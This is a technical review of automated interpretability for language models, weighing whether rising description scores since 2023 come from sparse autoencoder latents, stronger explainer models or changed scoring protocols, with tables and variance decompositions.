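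Some of the difference between 0.15 and 0.61 is due to the simulator rather than the explainer. Choi and colleagues had also fine-tuned the simulator, a Llama 3.1 8B model, to predict activations from descriptions of the same kind. When they scored the same descriptions using OpenAI's simulation prompt and a Llama 3.1 70B that had not been fine-tuned for the task, the average fell to 0.38. The fine-tuned simulator may be better at applying a description. As the researchers acknowledge, it may also have learned connections between wording and activations that a person would not recognise, in which case a higher score need not mean a clearer description.

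The remaining gap, from 0.15 to 0.38, still combines the effects of several changes. The study used Llama's neurons instead of GPT-2's, the text was different, and four fifths of the test passages came from where the neuron was most active, compared with half in OpenAI's sample. Even untrained GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's old prompt format scored above 0.15 in this setting. Comparisons within the study are more reliable. They show that selection and training both raise the scores of raw neurons, but not that these account for most of the rise since 2023.

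Choi and colleagues had practical reasons for staying with neurons. Describing neurons does not require training a second network, and the descriptions were already good enough to help users of Transluce's tools find the causes of some model errors. A neuron's mixture of meanings can also be informative. They found neurons associated with the Bible that were active on text with no biblical content, and if superposition causes this, looking at the neuron could reveal where an error begins. Two of the team, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, later joined Arora and Wu in writing *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which argues for neurons as units of analysis.

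### Explainers that run experiments

Choosing among finished descriptions works only if one of them is right. An explainer agent can instead propose an input, read the unit's activation on it, and use the result to decide what to write or try next. OpenAI's revision step was a limited version of this, and the company said it wanted models to eventually form and test hypotheses as a human interpretability researcher would.

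Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system for vision models in which GPT-4V could retrieve the images that most activated a unit, generate new images, edit existing ones and log its experiments. If a unit responded to pictures of dogs on grass, GPT-4V could remove the grass and check the activation again. On artificial units whose correct descriptions were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, a single-step method from 2022. But MILAN also selects its descriptions differently, so the comparison does not show how much the experiments contributed.

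Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, returned to raw neurons in language models. GPT-4o first describes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and splits the description into separate conditions, which a clustering step groups by meaning. The neurons they studied had on average between 2.2 and 5.5 such meanings, depending on the model and layer. For each meaning, GPT-4o then writes eight candidate descriptions, a simulator scores them, and GPT-4o tries to improve on the best for up to five rounds. GPT-4o sees the scores of earlier attempts but does not choose new inputs to test.

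Refinement raised the average correlation in all twelve layers tested across Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The gains were about 0.05 in Llama, for instance from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5, and mostly about 0.10 in the other two models. Some of this may be luck, because the loop keeps whichever of up to 40 candidates scores highest on a validation set, and the score, as the paper defines it, also uses validation text. When Choi and colleagues selected from 25 candidates in a similar way, scores on the passages used for selection and on new passages differed by 0.04 on average.

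The list of meanings matters to the argument for better units because an explainer that names all of a neuron's topics is not limited to what one short phrase can cover. Polysemanticity therefore limits short descriptions more than it limits explainers. But a reader has to keep five descriptions in mind for one neuron, and Liu and colleagues intend each description to cover only the passages that share its meaning. A correlation of 0.5 under those conditions is not comparable with one for a single phrase that has to cover everything the neuron does.

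*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of experimentation. It compared an agent with one-shot description on 120 sparse latents from three language models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same strongly activating passages. The agent began with four competing descriptions, wrote text to test each one, and accepted, rejected or refined each description after seeing the activations.

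Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a description predicts activations on new text, rose from 0.64 to 0.71 when averaged over the twelve layers in the study. Generative accuracy, which measures how often text written to fit the description activates the latent, nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.59. One case suggests why the gains differ so much. The one-shot description of a latent in Qwen3 4B was negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and narrowed the description to "can't". The two descriptions make the same predictions on any test passage without the other contractions, but someone writing new sentences from the broad one will soon use contractions that don't activate the latent. The generative test also suits the agent particularly well, because during its search the agent practises writing text that activates the latent.

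SAGE kept both the model and the latents fixed, so the gains come from the procedure. GPT-5's explanations scored lower when it had to describe a latent in one attempt, so the explainer was still limiting scores even after the move to sparse units.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report a seemingly stronger result. For each description, their agent writes 12 sentences that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls, then runs all 24 through the subject model. It ranks competing descriptions by seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and uses each description's weakest measures to guide revisions. On latents from Gemma 2 models, they tested whether the original one-shot description or one of up to four revisions ranked highest.

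| Model that writes and revises | Latents | Original ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

However, four revisions competed with each original, so a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time even if all five descriptions were equally good. By that standard, Gemini's revisions were about as good as its originals. Claude's originals came first for 10 of 60 latents, compared with the 12 expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini's originals won almost twice as often as chance, which suggests that its typical revision made the description worse. These win rates don't show that revision improves the average description. They are consistent with the claim that revising well takes a capable model, although the three models worked on different numbers of latents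 and Claude worked on only one layer.

Individual cases are more persuasive. For one latent, the one-shot description mentioned expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology, while the agent's revised description identified informal French, which the original had missed. The original still had a detection F1, which combines false alarms and misses, of 0.89, and the revision reached 1.00. The detection test used only five passages of each kind, and a description can evidently classify most of them correctly even when it misidentifies what the latent responds to.

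Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also applied the agent to 14 neurons without an SAE. Its descriptions predicted activity on test prompts with 75 per cent accuracy on average. But these neurons came from a model whose training had forced most of its weights to zero, which tends to give each neuron a clearer role. The result supports using neurons as units, but it does not show that a good explainer can make sense of neurons in ordinary models.

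More recent agents test a wider range of behaviour. DAFI, the system in *From Input to Output* (2026), can insert every token of the vocabulary into short templates to find which ones activate a latent. It also changes the latent's activity and examines the effect on the model's output. When a revision succeeds, DAFI stores the strategy as a skill to reuse on later latents, so the explainer can improve with practice.

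### Explainers that read activations

These explainers all learn about a unit from text. Some newer explainers instead take the unit's direction as an input, in the same form as a language model's own activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) inserted the direction of an SAE latent into the explainer's prompt as if it were the vector for a word, and trained the explainer to output the latent's existing description. The explainer could then describe latents absent from its training data, without being given any passages that activated them.

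The latents came from Llama 3.1 8B. When the explainer was another copy of that model, its descriptions of new latents had an average simulation score of 0.451, compared with 0.433 for the existing text-based descriptions. Copying the description of the most similar latent in the training data scored 0.337, so the explainer had learned to do more than look up the closest match. Its small advantage over the existing descriptions is a little surprising, because it was trained to imitate such descriptions. Perhaps training on many of them averaged out some of their individual errors.

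A stronger explainer did not do better here. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.395 when it learned from scratch to translate the smaller model's directions into its own, and 0.452 when the researchers trained that translation beforehand. On whole activation vectors instead of single latents, the 8B model scored 0.497 and the 70B model scored at most 0.338. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to privileged access, meaning that a model can best explain representations similar to its own. If so, no single ranking of explainers holds for every subject model, because the best explainer for one may be a poor one for another.

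Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, used a related method with Gemma 3 models of three sizes. They added a latent's direction to the model's activations partway through the network and trained the later layers to describe the latent. With equal amounts of training data, and in the earliest layer they tested for each model, 15 per cent of the 1B model's descriptions agreed with a carefully filtered reference, compared with 35 per cent for the 4B and 49 per cent for the 27B. This increase can't be attributed to explainer size alone, because each explainer described latents from its own model, so the units changed too. Agreement with a text-based reference also doesn't directly measure how well a description predicts activity.

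Other systems don't use latents. The models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) learn to answer arbitrary questions about an activation vector, including questions quite unlike those in their training. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) outlines an approach by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues called a natural language autoencoder, which uses two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. The description replaces an SAE's latents, and for each new activation the explainer selects which parts to name.

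Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions readable and informative for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The descriptions also contained false claims about the text the model had been reading, and the rate of false claims did not fall with further training. Researchers cannot use such systems to test whether units or explainers matter more, because the systems have no separate units to hold fixed while the explainer changes.

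## The case that the measurement changed

The arguments for better units and for better explainers both assume that scores rose on a common scale. A third view denies this. Researchers also changed how they score descriptions over those years, so numbers from different papers do not form one series, and part of the apparent rise belongs to neither the units nor the explainers. If p₀ is the protocol of 2023 and p₁ a later one, the difference between two published scores splits as follows:

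S(u₁, e₁, p₁) − S(u₀, e₀, p₀) = [S(u₁, e₁, p₁) − S(u₁, e₁, p₀)] + [S(u₁, e₁, p₀) − S(u₀, e₀, p₀)]

Some of the rise in scores may come from grading the new descriptions with a new test instead of the 2023 test. Better units and better explainers can account only for the rest. Running recent descriptions through the 2023 test would measure the effect of changing the test. Without that, one can consider whether each change in the protocol raises or lowers scores. The same check applies to the subject model, which also differs between the papers being compared.

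| What changed | 2023 | Later work | Push on published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Correlation, chance 0 | Often classification accuracy, chance 0.5 | Up |
| Test passages | Strongest and random excerpts | Often active passages of all strengths, with as many inactive ones | Either way |
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Larger models such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Probably down |
| Scorer | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 | Newer general models, or simulators trained for the task | Up |

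### Correlation and accuracy

The change of metric is the easiest to correct for, at least in part. Paulo and colleagues checked what chance looks like by scoring random descriptions. These got a median of 0.51 for both fuzzing and detection, and −0.02 for simulation. The real descriptions of latents in Gemma 2 9B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, which is

(0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.52

of the way from chance to a perfect score. A correlation of 0.76 is 0.76 of the way, so the two numbers cannot stand side by side.

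Rescaling corrects the starting point, but the tasks still differ. When Paulo and colleagues ran simulation on 100 latents from the same SAE, with the same explainer and scorer, the median score was 0.29. That is about twice OpenAI's average of 0.15 for neurons, while the fuzzing score of 0.76 is about five times that average, so the size of the apparent improvement depends on the metric. Both comparisons are imperfect because the subject model and the passages also differ.

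The relation between accuracy and correlation also depends on how many of the test passages are active. Suppose a scorer is right about 76 per cent of active passages and 76 per cent of inactive ones. If half of the passages are active, the correlation between its yes-or-no answers and the truth is 0.52, the same as the rescaled accuracy. If a share π of the passages is active and the scorer says yes to a share q of them, the correlation is

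r = 0.52 × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

For a latent that is active in one passage in a thousand, q is about 0.24 and r is about 0.04. The scorer is as good as before, and its balanced accuracy is still 0.76, but almost everything it now labels as active is a false alarm. Because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how often the latent is active, it is steadier but less informative about how well a description would work on ordinary text.

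The metrics also rank descriptions differently. Across 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation scores, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One latent, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to identify whether the marked text was part of a web address, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the address would activate the latent. Another latent, described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is below chance.

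None of this makes the newer metrics worse. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Simulation also costs about six times as much as detection, which gave them a practical reason to switch. But even a well-justified change of metric can make new scores impossible to compare with old ones.

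### Passages and subject models

The effect of the choice of passages on scores is less clear. OpenAI's top-and-random sample favoured neurons that behave simply when strongly active. Later tests often include weak activations, which are harder to predict, so they should lower scores. But those tests also draw their inactive passages at random, and a random passage is usually unrelated to a very sparse latent, so it is easy to reject even with a description that is too broad.

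The choice of passages shown to the explainer also affects scores. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the passages with the highest activations, the median fuzzing score was 0.73, compared with 0.77 when they sampled from the whole range of activations. Scores for some latents changed more, in both directions. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a description of buffers as things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range also contained "buff" and "Buffy", and a description that included them scored 0.95 and 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples were clearly about food, and the resulting description scored 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample produced a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54.

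The corpus also determines which units receive a score. In the SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the latents were never active in ten million tokens of the web corpus that Paulo and colleagues used. In the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 per cent were never active. Median detection scores barely differed, at 0.74 on the web corpus and 0.76 on the Pile. Two papers could therefore report nearly the same average for noticeably different sets of latents.

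The move to larger subject models probably made the rise in scores smaller. OpenAI had found that neuron scores fell as the subject model grew. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI found a similar pattern for latents, with descriptions for Llama 3 8B scoring lower than those for GPT-2. It suggested that the Llama SAE might have too few latents for the model's size, or that its latents might need more complex descriptions.

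### Stronger scorers

A description's score depends on both whether the description is right and how well the scorer applies it. To isolate the scorer's effect, Paulo and colleagues gave the same descriptions to three scorers and reported the median scores.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
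| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Replacing the smallest scorer with Llama 70B raised fuzzing by 0.06 without any change to a unit or a description. Claude scored no higher than Llama 70B on fuzzing and slightly lower on detection, but it did better on simulation, the most demanding of the three tasks. These results call for some caution because the paper reports identical fuzzing and detection results for Llama 8B, down to the quartiles, in a separate comparison where it served as an explainer. That could be a coincidence, or figures from one table may have ended up in the other. However, EleutherAI had already reported the same tendency in 2024. It also found that scores from scorers of different sizes were correlated, and suggested estimating a calibration curve to convert between them.

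A simple model shows what a weak scorer does to a comparison. Let A be the accuracy that a description would reach if the scorer always applied it correctly, and let the scorer reverse the correct application in a share m of cases. The observed accuracy is then

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − 2m)

If Llama 70B made no such errors, Llama 8B would have to make them about 12 per cent of the time to lower the score from 0.76 to 0.70. That error rate would shrink every gap by the same factor, so a true difference of 0.10 between two kinds of unit would be measured as 0.077. A better scorer therefore raises the scores of good descriptions and widens the apparent lead of whichever unit or explainer is ahead.

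Training a scorer for the task can matter much more than its size. Switching from an untrained scorer with OpenAI's prompt to Choi and colleagues' own trained simulator raised the score of their published neuron descriptions by 0.23, which is more than OpenAI's average score for GPT-2 XL.

### The best descriptions of 2023 under another test

The audit by Huang and colleagues is the clearest early case of a new test reversing an earlier conclusion, because the neurons and GPT-4's descriptions of them stayed the same. The descriptions had all scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test but averaged an F1 of 0.56 in the new one.

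Ten excerpts would often be too few to reveal the errors. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for "color-related words" was active on "violet and pink" but not on "magenta". Someone who saw only the high score would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

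Huang and colleagues also showed how much a result depends on the baseline. They took groups of neurons whose descriptions resembled the one being tested and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to predict where the description applied. With 16 such neurons, the probe reached an F1 of 0.73, but a probe trained on 16 randomly chosen neurons from a layer did almost as well, at 0.69. With one neuron, the gap was much larger, 0.60 against 0.29 for a randomly chosen neuron.

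Huang and colleagues separately tested whether changing a neuron's value changed the model's output as its explanation predicted. Given the prompt "The year after 2000 is", for example, GPT-2 XL should continue with 2001. They replaced the value of a neuron described as responding to years with its value on a prompt that named another year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to match the other prompt. They concluded that even the most confident explanations had "little to no causal efficacy".

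If the 2023 test was too lenient, the true starting scores for the audited neurons were lower than published, and a later study with a stricter test could give much better descriptions the same score. The audit's findings can't be extended to all 307,200 neurons, however, because it covers only the small group with the highest scores, and selecting on a noisy score tends to favor neurons that scored high partly by chance.

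### How far the protocol alone moves a score

The evidence so far concerns one change at a time. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four parts of the pipeline and compared their effects with the effect of using a different kind of SAE. They worked with two subject models: Pythia-160M, which is small, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They changed one of the following at a time:

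- the corpus: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub;
- the draw: five random selections of ten passages from the 100 on which a latent was most active;
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the team used a metric called purity, for which the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept. Purity is high if the passages with the strongest activations are the ones that express the concept.

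To measure whether a latent keeps its score when the pipeline changes, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)]

The variance between latents measures lasting differences, where some latents score higher than others under every condition. The variance within latents measures how much each latent's score changes between conditions. If lasting differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each latent's own score varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the ICC is 0.5, and the authors call reliability below that level poor. An estimated ICC can be slightly negative when latents differ no more than the variation within them would produce by chance.

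Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

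Rewording a description made little difference to simulation or detection, but changing the passages made a large difference. For one latent in Pythia, all five draws of passages led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than two random lists would.

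Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a low ICC for the corpus is less of a problem, because a latent may really behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles. They do not think this fully explains the low ICC, since scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, both general web text.

The study concludes that fuzzing is unreliable, but its results may reflect this version of the test more than fuzzing in general. Its average fuzzing scores were only between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76. When nearly every latent scores about 0.5, there is hardly any lasting difference between latents for the ICC to measure. EleutherAI's scorer also failed badly at recognising wrongly marked passages in 2024.

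### From single latents to averages

Instability in single latents need not affect a published average, because errors in different directions cancel out. The rise since 2023 is a rise in averages, so averages matter most here. On Pythia, the mean simulation score was 0.705 on the Pile, 0.674 on C4, 0.663 on Wikipedia and 0.567 on code. The gap of 0.14 between the Pile and code comes from the corpus alone, and is nearly as large as the average score of OpenAI's neurons. The mean detection score varied much less, from 0.655 to 0.688, and was highest on code, where simulation was lowest.

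The draws had a far larger effect. The mean simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. Each mean covers roughly 240 latents, so independent random selections should move it by only about 0.02. The means for Apertus follow the same order and differ from those for Pythia by less than 0.07 in every draw. Something common to all latents within a draw must have shifted the scores. Perhaps the program used the same random seed for every latent, and so picked passages of the same ranks in the same order for each one. If so, some of the apparent sampling noise is an artefact of the experiment.

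The simulation results also call for caution. Van der Ben and colleagues define the metric token by token, as OpenAI did, but they prompt the scorer for a single number per passage. If the code follows the prompt, the study tested a less stable version of the simulation score, because a correlation over a handful of passages is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens.

The headline result comes from a variance decomposition, which treats each score as a sum:

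score = overall mean + latent + corpus + draw + explainer + kind of SAE

Each term after the mean has its own variance, and the model estimates how much of the total each one contributes. The published results also include a share for paraphrases. For simulation on Pythia, the draw contributed 50 per cent, the corpus 38, the explainer 5, the paraphrase 4 and the kind of SAE 2. For detection, the corpus contributed the most, 60 per cent, and the kind of SAE contributed 1. The kind of SAE contributed at most 3 per cent in every case except detection on Apertus, where it contributed 15. On both language models and all four metrics, the pipeline choices together contributed more than the kind of SAE.

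These percentages are rough. The five sources add up to about 100 per cent, which leaves no share for differences between latents, although the formula includes them. The shares therefore seem to describe only the variation that these five choices produced. The paper's main text also gives somewhat different figures from its full table, such as 59 per cent instead of 50 for the draw in simulation. The authors call the estimates approximate because they did not test every combination of conditions.

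A factor's share of the variance depends on how different its tested values are. The two explainers were similar in strength by design, with mean simulation scores on Pythia of 0.740 and 0.753. Variance grows with the square of the gap, so two explainers ten times as far apart would contribute a hundred times as much. A share of 5 per cent therefore shows that exchanging one small commercial model for another matters little, but not that the choice of explainer matters little in general.

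The same applies to units. The study compared three kinds of SAE: a standard one, a BatchTopK one (a variant of TopK) and a Matryoshka one, which learns nested sets of latents. It did not include neurons, so a small difference among sparse latents is not evidence about the step from neurons to latents, which the argument for better units relies on. Even among the SAEs, the averages differed more than the variance shares suggest. Mean simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.602 for the Matryoshka SAE to 0.756 for the standard one, a slightly wider range than the one across corpora. On Apertus, however, the Matryoshka SAE scored highest, so the comparison does not support a stable ranking.

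Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their scoring over several draws and report how stable the results are, along with the corpus, the sampling method and the explainer. Their findings are good reason to distrust a difference of 0.05 or 0.10 between papers that used different passages. The findings cannot show that the whole rise since 2023 comes from measurement, because the gap between neurons and latents, or between weak and strong explainers, would then have to disappear under a single protocol.

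## How large each effect is when the other is held fixed

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Paulo and colleagues compared both units and explainers under one protocol and found a score gap in each comparison. They compared neurons with latents while one model wrote every description, and they compared small and large explainers on the same units. The gap between neurons and latents was more than twice the gap between small and large explainers. They did not test one combination, neurons described by a weak explainer, so the exact size of each effect can't be determined. The scores they report are still enough to show which effect was larger.

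### Three of the four scores

Most of the tests used a set of over 500 latents from Gemma 2 9B. Each latent's 100 active test passages came in equal numbers from every tenth of its activation distribution. Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to four bits per weight, was both explainer and scorer except in tests that changed one of them.

Neurons in models like these are rarely at exactly zero, so there is no obvious line between active and inactive passages. Paulo and colleagues therefore counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token as active, or the 256 most active in another version. In most layers of the Gemma SAEs, between 30 and 55 latents are active on a token, so the 32-neuron version makes neurons about as sparse as the latents. As a lower baseline, the researchers also scored an SAE with random weights and 131,072 latents, 50 of them active at a time.

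The table gives median scores, with the range of the middle half of the units in brackets.

| Subject model | Unit | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Latents of a random SAE | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, about 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
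| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, about 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on MLP output, about 262,000 latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on residual stream, about 262,000 latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |

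On Gemma, going from the sparser neurons to the larger SAE raises the fuzzing score by 0.14 and the detection score by 0.15. On Llama, going from neurons to an SAE on the same kind of layer raises them by 0.24 and 0.26. Llama's neurons scored about the same as the random SAE, so a description of them could get very little right.

Neuron and latent scores overlap. On fuzzing, a quarter of Gemma's neurons score 0.70 or more, and a quarter of its latents score 0.67 or less. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, a random latent outscores a random neuron about 78 per cent of the time on Gemma and more than 90 per cent on Llama.

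The Gemma figure of 0.14 includes more than the effect of replacing neurons with latents. The larger SAE reads the residual stream, whereas the neurons are inside MLP blocks. Location probably explains little of the gap, because on Llama, where both locations were tested, SAEs on the residual stream scored only 0.02 higher on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection. SAE width matters about as much, since the narrower Gemma SAE scored 0.03 lower on fuzzing. Sparsifying the neurons, by contrast, narrows the gap. On Gemma, loosening the cut-off to 256 lowers the neurons' fuzzing score from 0.62 to 0.59, and the neurons that OpenAI explained in 2023 were not sparsified at all. Unsparsified neurons might score even lower, in which case the switch researchers actually made after 2023, from unsparsified neurons to latents, raised scores by more than 0.14.

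*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also supports the score for latents. It applied the same scoring method to latents from its own SAEs, with Llama 3.2 1B as a subject model, and got median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.75 for detection. More specific latents tended to score higher. The neuron scores used below come only from Paulo and colleagues.

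For the comparison of explainers, the units were latents from the larger Gemma SAE. The table again gives medians.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

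The embedding score uses a small network to turn the description and the passages into vectors, so no language model has to judge each passage. The score is the probability that a random active passage lies closer to the description than a random inactive one does. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B raises the fuzzing score by 0.06, the detection score by 0.04 and each of the other measures by 0.03. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude changes fuzzing and detection by 0.01 each, in opposite directions. EleutherAI found in 2024 that better models also wrote better descriptions of 350 GPT-2 latents, so the improvement is not limited to Gemma.

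Llama 8B's descriptions scored 0.19 higher on fuzzing than a random description, which is most of the 0.25 gain from Llama 70B's. This is what one would expect if many latents respond to something that almost any competent reader would notice. The number of passages shown to the explainer also has a modest effect. Llama 70B's descriptions scored 0.73 on fuzzing with ten passages instead of forty, and 0.75 with sixty. Going from the 8B to the 70B model therefore raised the score about twice as much as adding thirty passages did, and replacing neurons with latents raised it more than either.

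### Dividing the gain

The comparison starts with neurons described by Llama 8B and ends with latents described by Llama 70B. Fuzzing scores on Gemma are available for three of the four combinations of unit and explainer, and x stands for the missing score.

| | Llama 8B explains | Llama 70B explains |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, top 32 per token | x | 0.62 |
| Latents of the larger SAE | 0.70 | 0.76 |

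The total gain is 0.76 − x. The units' part of it depends on the order of the changes. If the units change first, they add 0.70 − x, and if the explainer changes first, the units add 0.76 − 0.62, or 0.14. Since researchers changed both over the same years, neither order has a better claim. A reasonable solution is to average the two:

unit part = ½ [(0.70 − x) + (0.76 − 0.62)] = (0.84 − x) / 2

explainer part = ½ [(0.62 − x) + (0.76 − 0.70)] = (0.68 − x) / 2

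Game theorists use the same rule, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint payoff among players. The two parts add up to the total gain because each receives half of the interaction, which here is

0.76 − 0.70 − 0.62 + x = x − 0.56

The missing score should lie between 0.51 and 0.62, because a description by Llama 8B should do at least as well as a random one, and there is no reason to expect it to beat one by Llama 70B. The next table shows the units' share of the total gain, as a percentage, for scores across this range.

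| x | Total gain | Interaction | Share if units change first | Share if explainer changes first | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 76% | 56% | 66% |
| 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 65% | 82% | 74% |
| 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 57% | 100% | 79% |

So the units account for between about 66 and 79 per cent of the gain. A plausible guess for x is 0.59, which assumes that Llama 8B covers about three quarters of the distance from a random description's score to Llama 70B's on neurons, as it does on latents. Even the sign of the interaction depends on x. At the bottom of the range, the larger explainer raises scores more for neurons than for latents, and at the top it raises them only for latents.

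Which part is larger does not depend on x at all. Subtracting the explainer part from the unit part gives

(0.84 − x) / 2 − (0.68 − x) / 2 = 0.08

This is the difference between 0.70 and 0.62. Under this rule, the units get more credit than the explainer whenever new units with the old explainer outscore old units with the new explainer. Llama 8B's descriptions of latents scored higher than Llama 70B's descriptions of neurons, so the units get more credit whatever the missing score is.

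The result is somewhat stronger for detection, where the scores to compare are 0.70 and 0.59, and the units' average share ranges from 74 per cent if x is 0.51 to 87 per cent if x is 0.59. There is no comparison of explainers for Llama 3.1 8B as the subject model. If the explainer effect on its latents is 0.06, as it is for Gemma, the units' share of the fuzzing gain is between 82 and 88 per cent for latents from the MLP output. Neurons score 0.55 with a 70B explainer, so the score with a smaller explainer could be at most 0.04 lower before it reached the level of random descriptions.

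### What could change the result

The 0.70 for Llama 8B as an explainer is the least certain number in the calculation, because it matches the model's result as a scorer and may have been copied from it by mistake. An earlier version of the paper makes that unlikely. There, Llama 8B has a median fuzzing score of 0.69 as a scorer, with the middle half of scores between 0.61 and 0.77. In the later version, the median is 0.70 and the middle half runs from 0.60 to 0.81. Paulo and colleagues also wrote in the earlier version that a small scorer lowers scores as much as a small explainer does, so the two medians should be similar. If there was a copying error, it more probably affected the scorer's row, because those figures changed. The explainer result would have to be wrong by more than 0.08 for the explainer to account for the larger part of the difference.

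The gap of 0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 units and the spread in the tables, the standard error of a median is a little under 0.01, so the gap is several standard errors wide if the neuron samples were about as large. The difference of 0.01 between Llama 70B and Claude could easily be due to chance.

The difference between two medians can differ from the median of the differences. Suppose a small explainer scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on three units, and a larger one scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The median score rises by 0.1, but the median change is 0 because two of the three units did not change. Averages would avoid this problem, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. In the Gemma data, the middle half of the scores is spread almost evenly around each median, so averages would probably give similar results.

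The shares also depend on the scale. The original scale counts a rise from 0.51 to 0.57 the same as a rise from 0.70 to 0.76, though one may be harder to achieve than the other. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), stretch differences near the top of the scale. Using log-odds, the units' average share ranges from 66 to 77 per cent, so switching to them makes little difference. The comparison of 0.70 with 0.62 is more reliable than any percentage because no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can reverse it.

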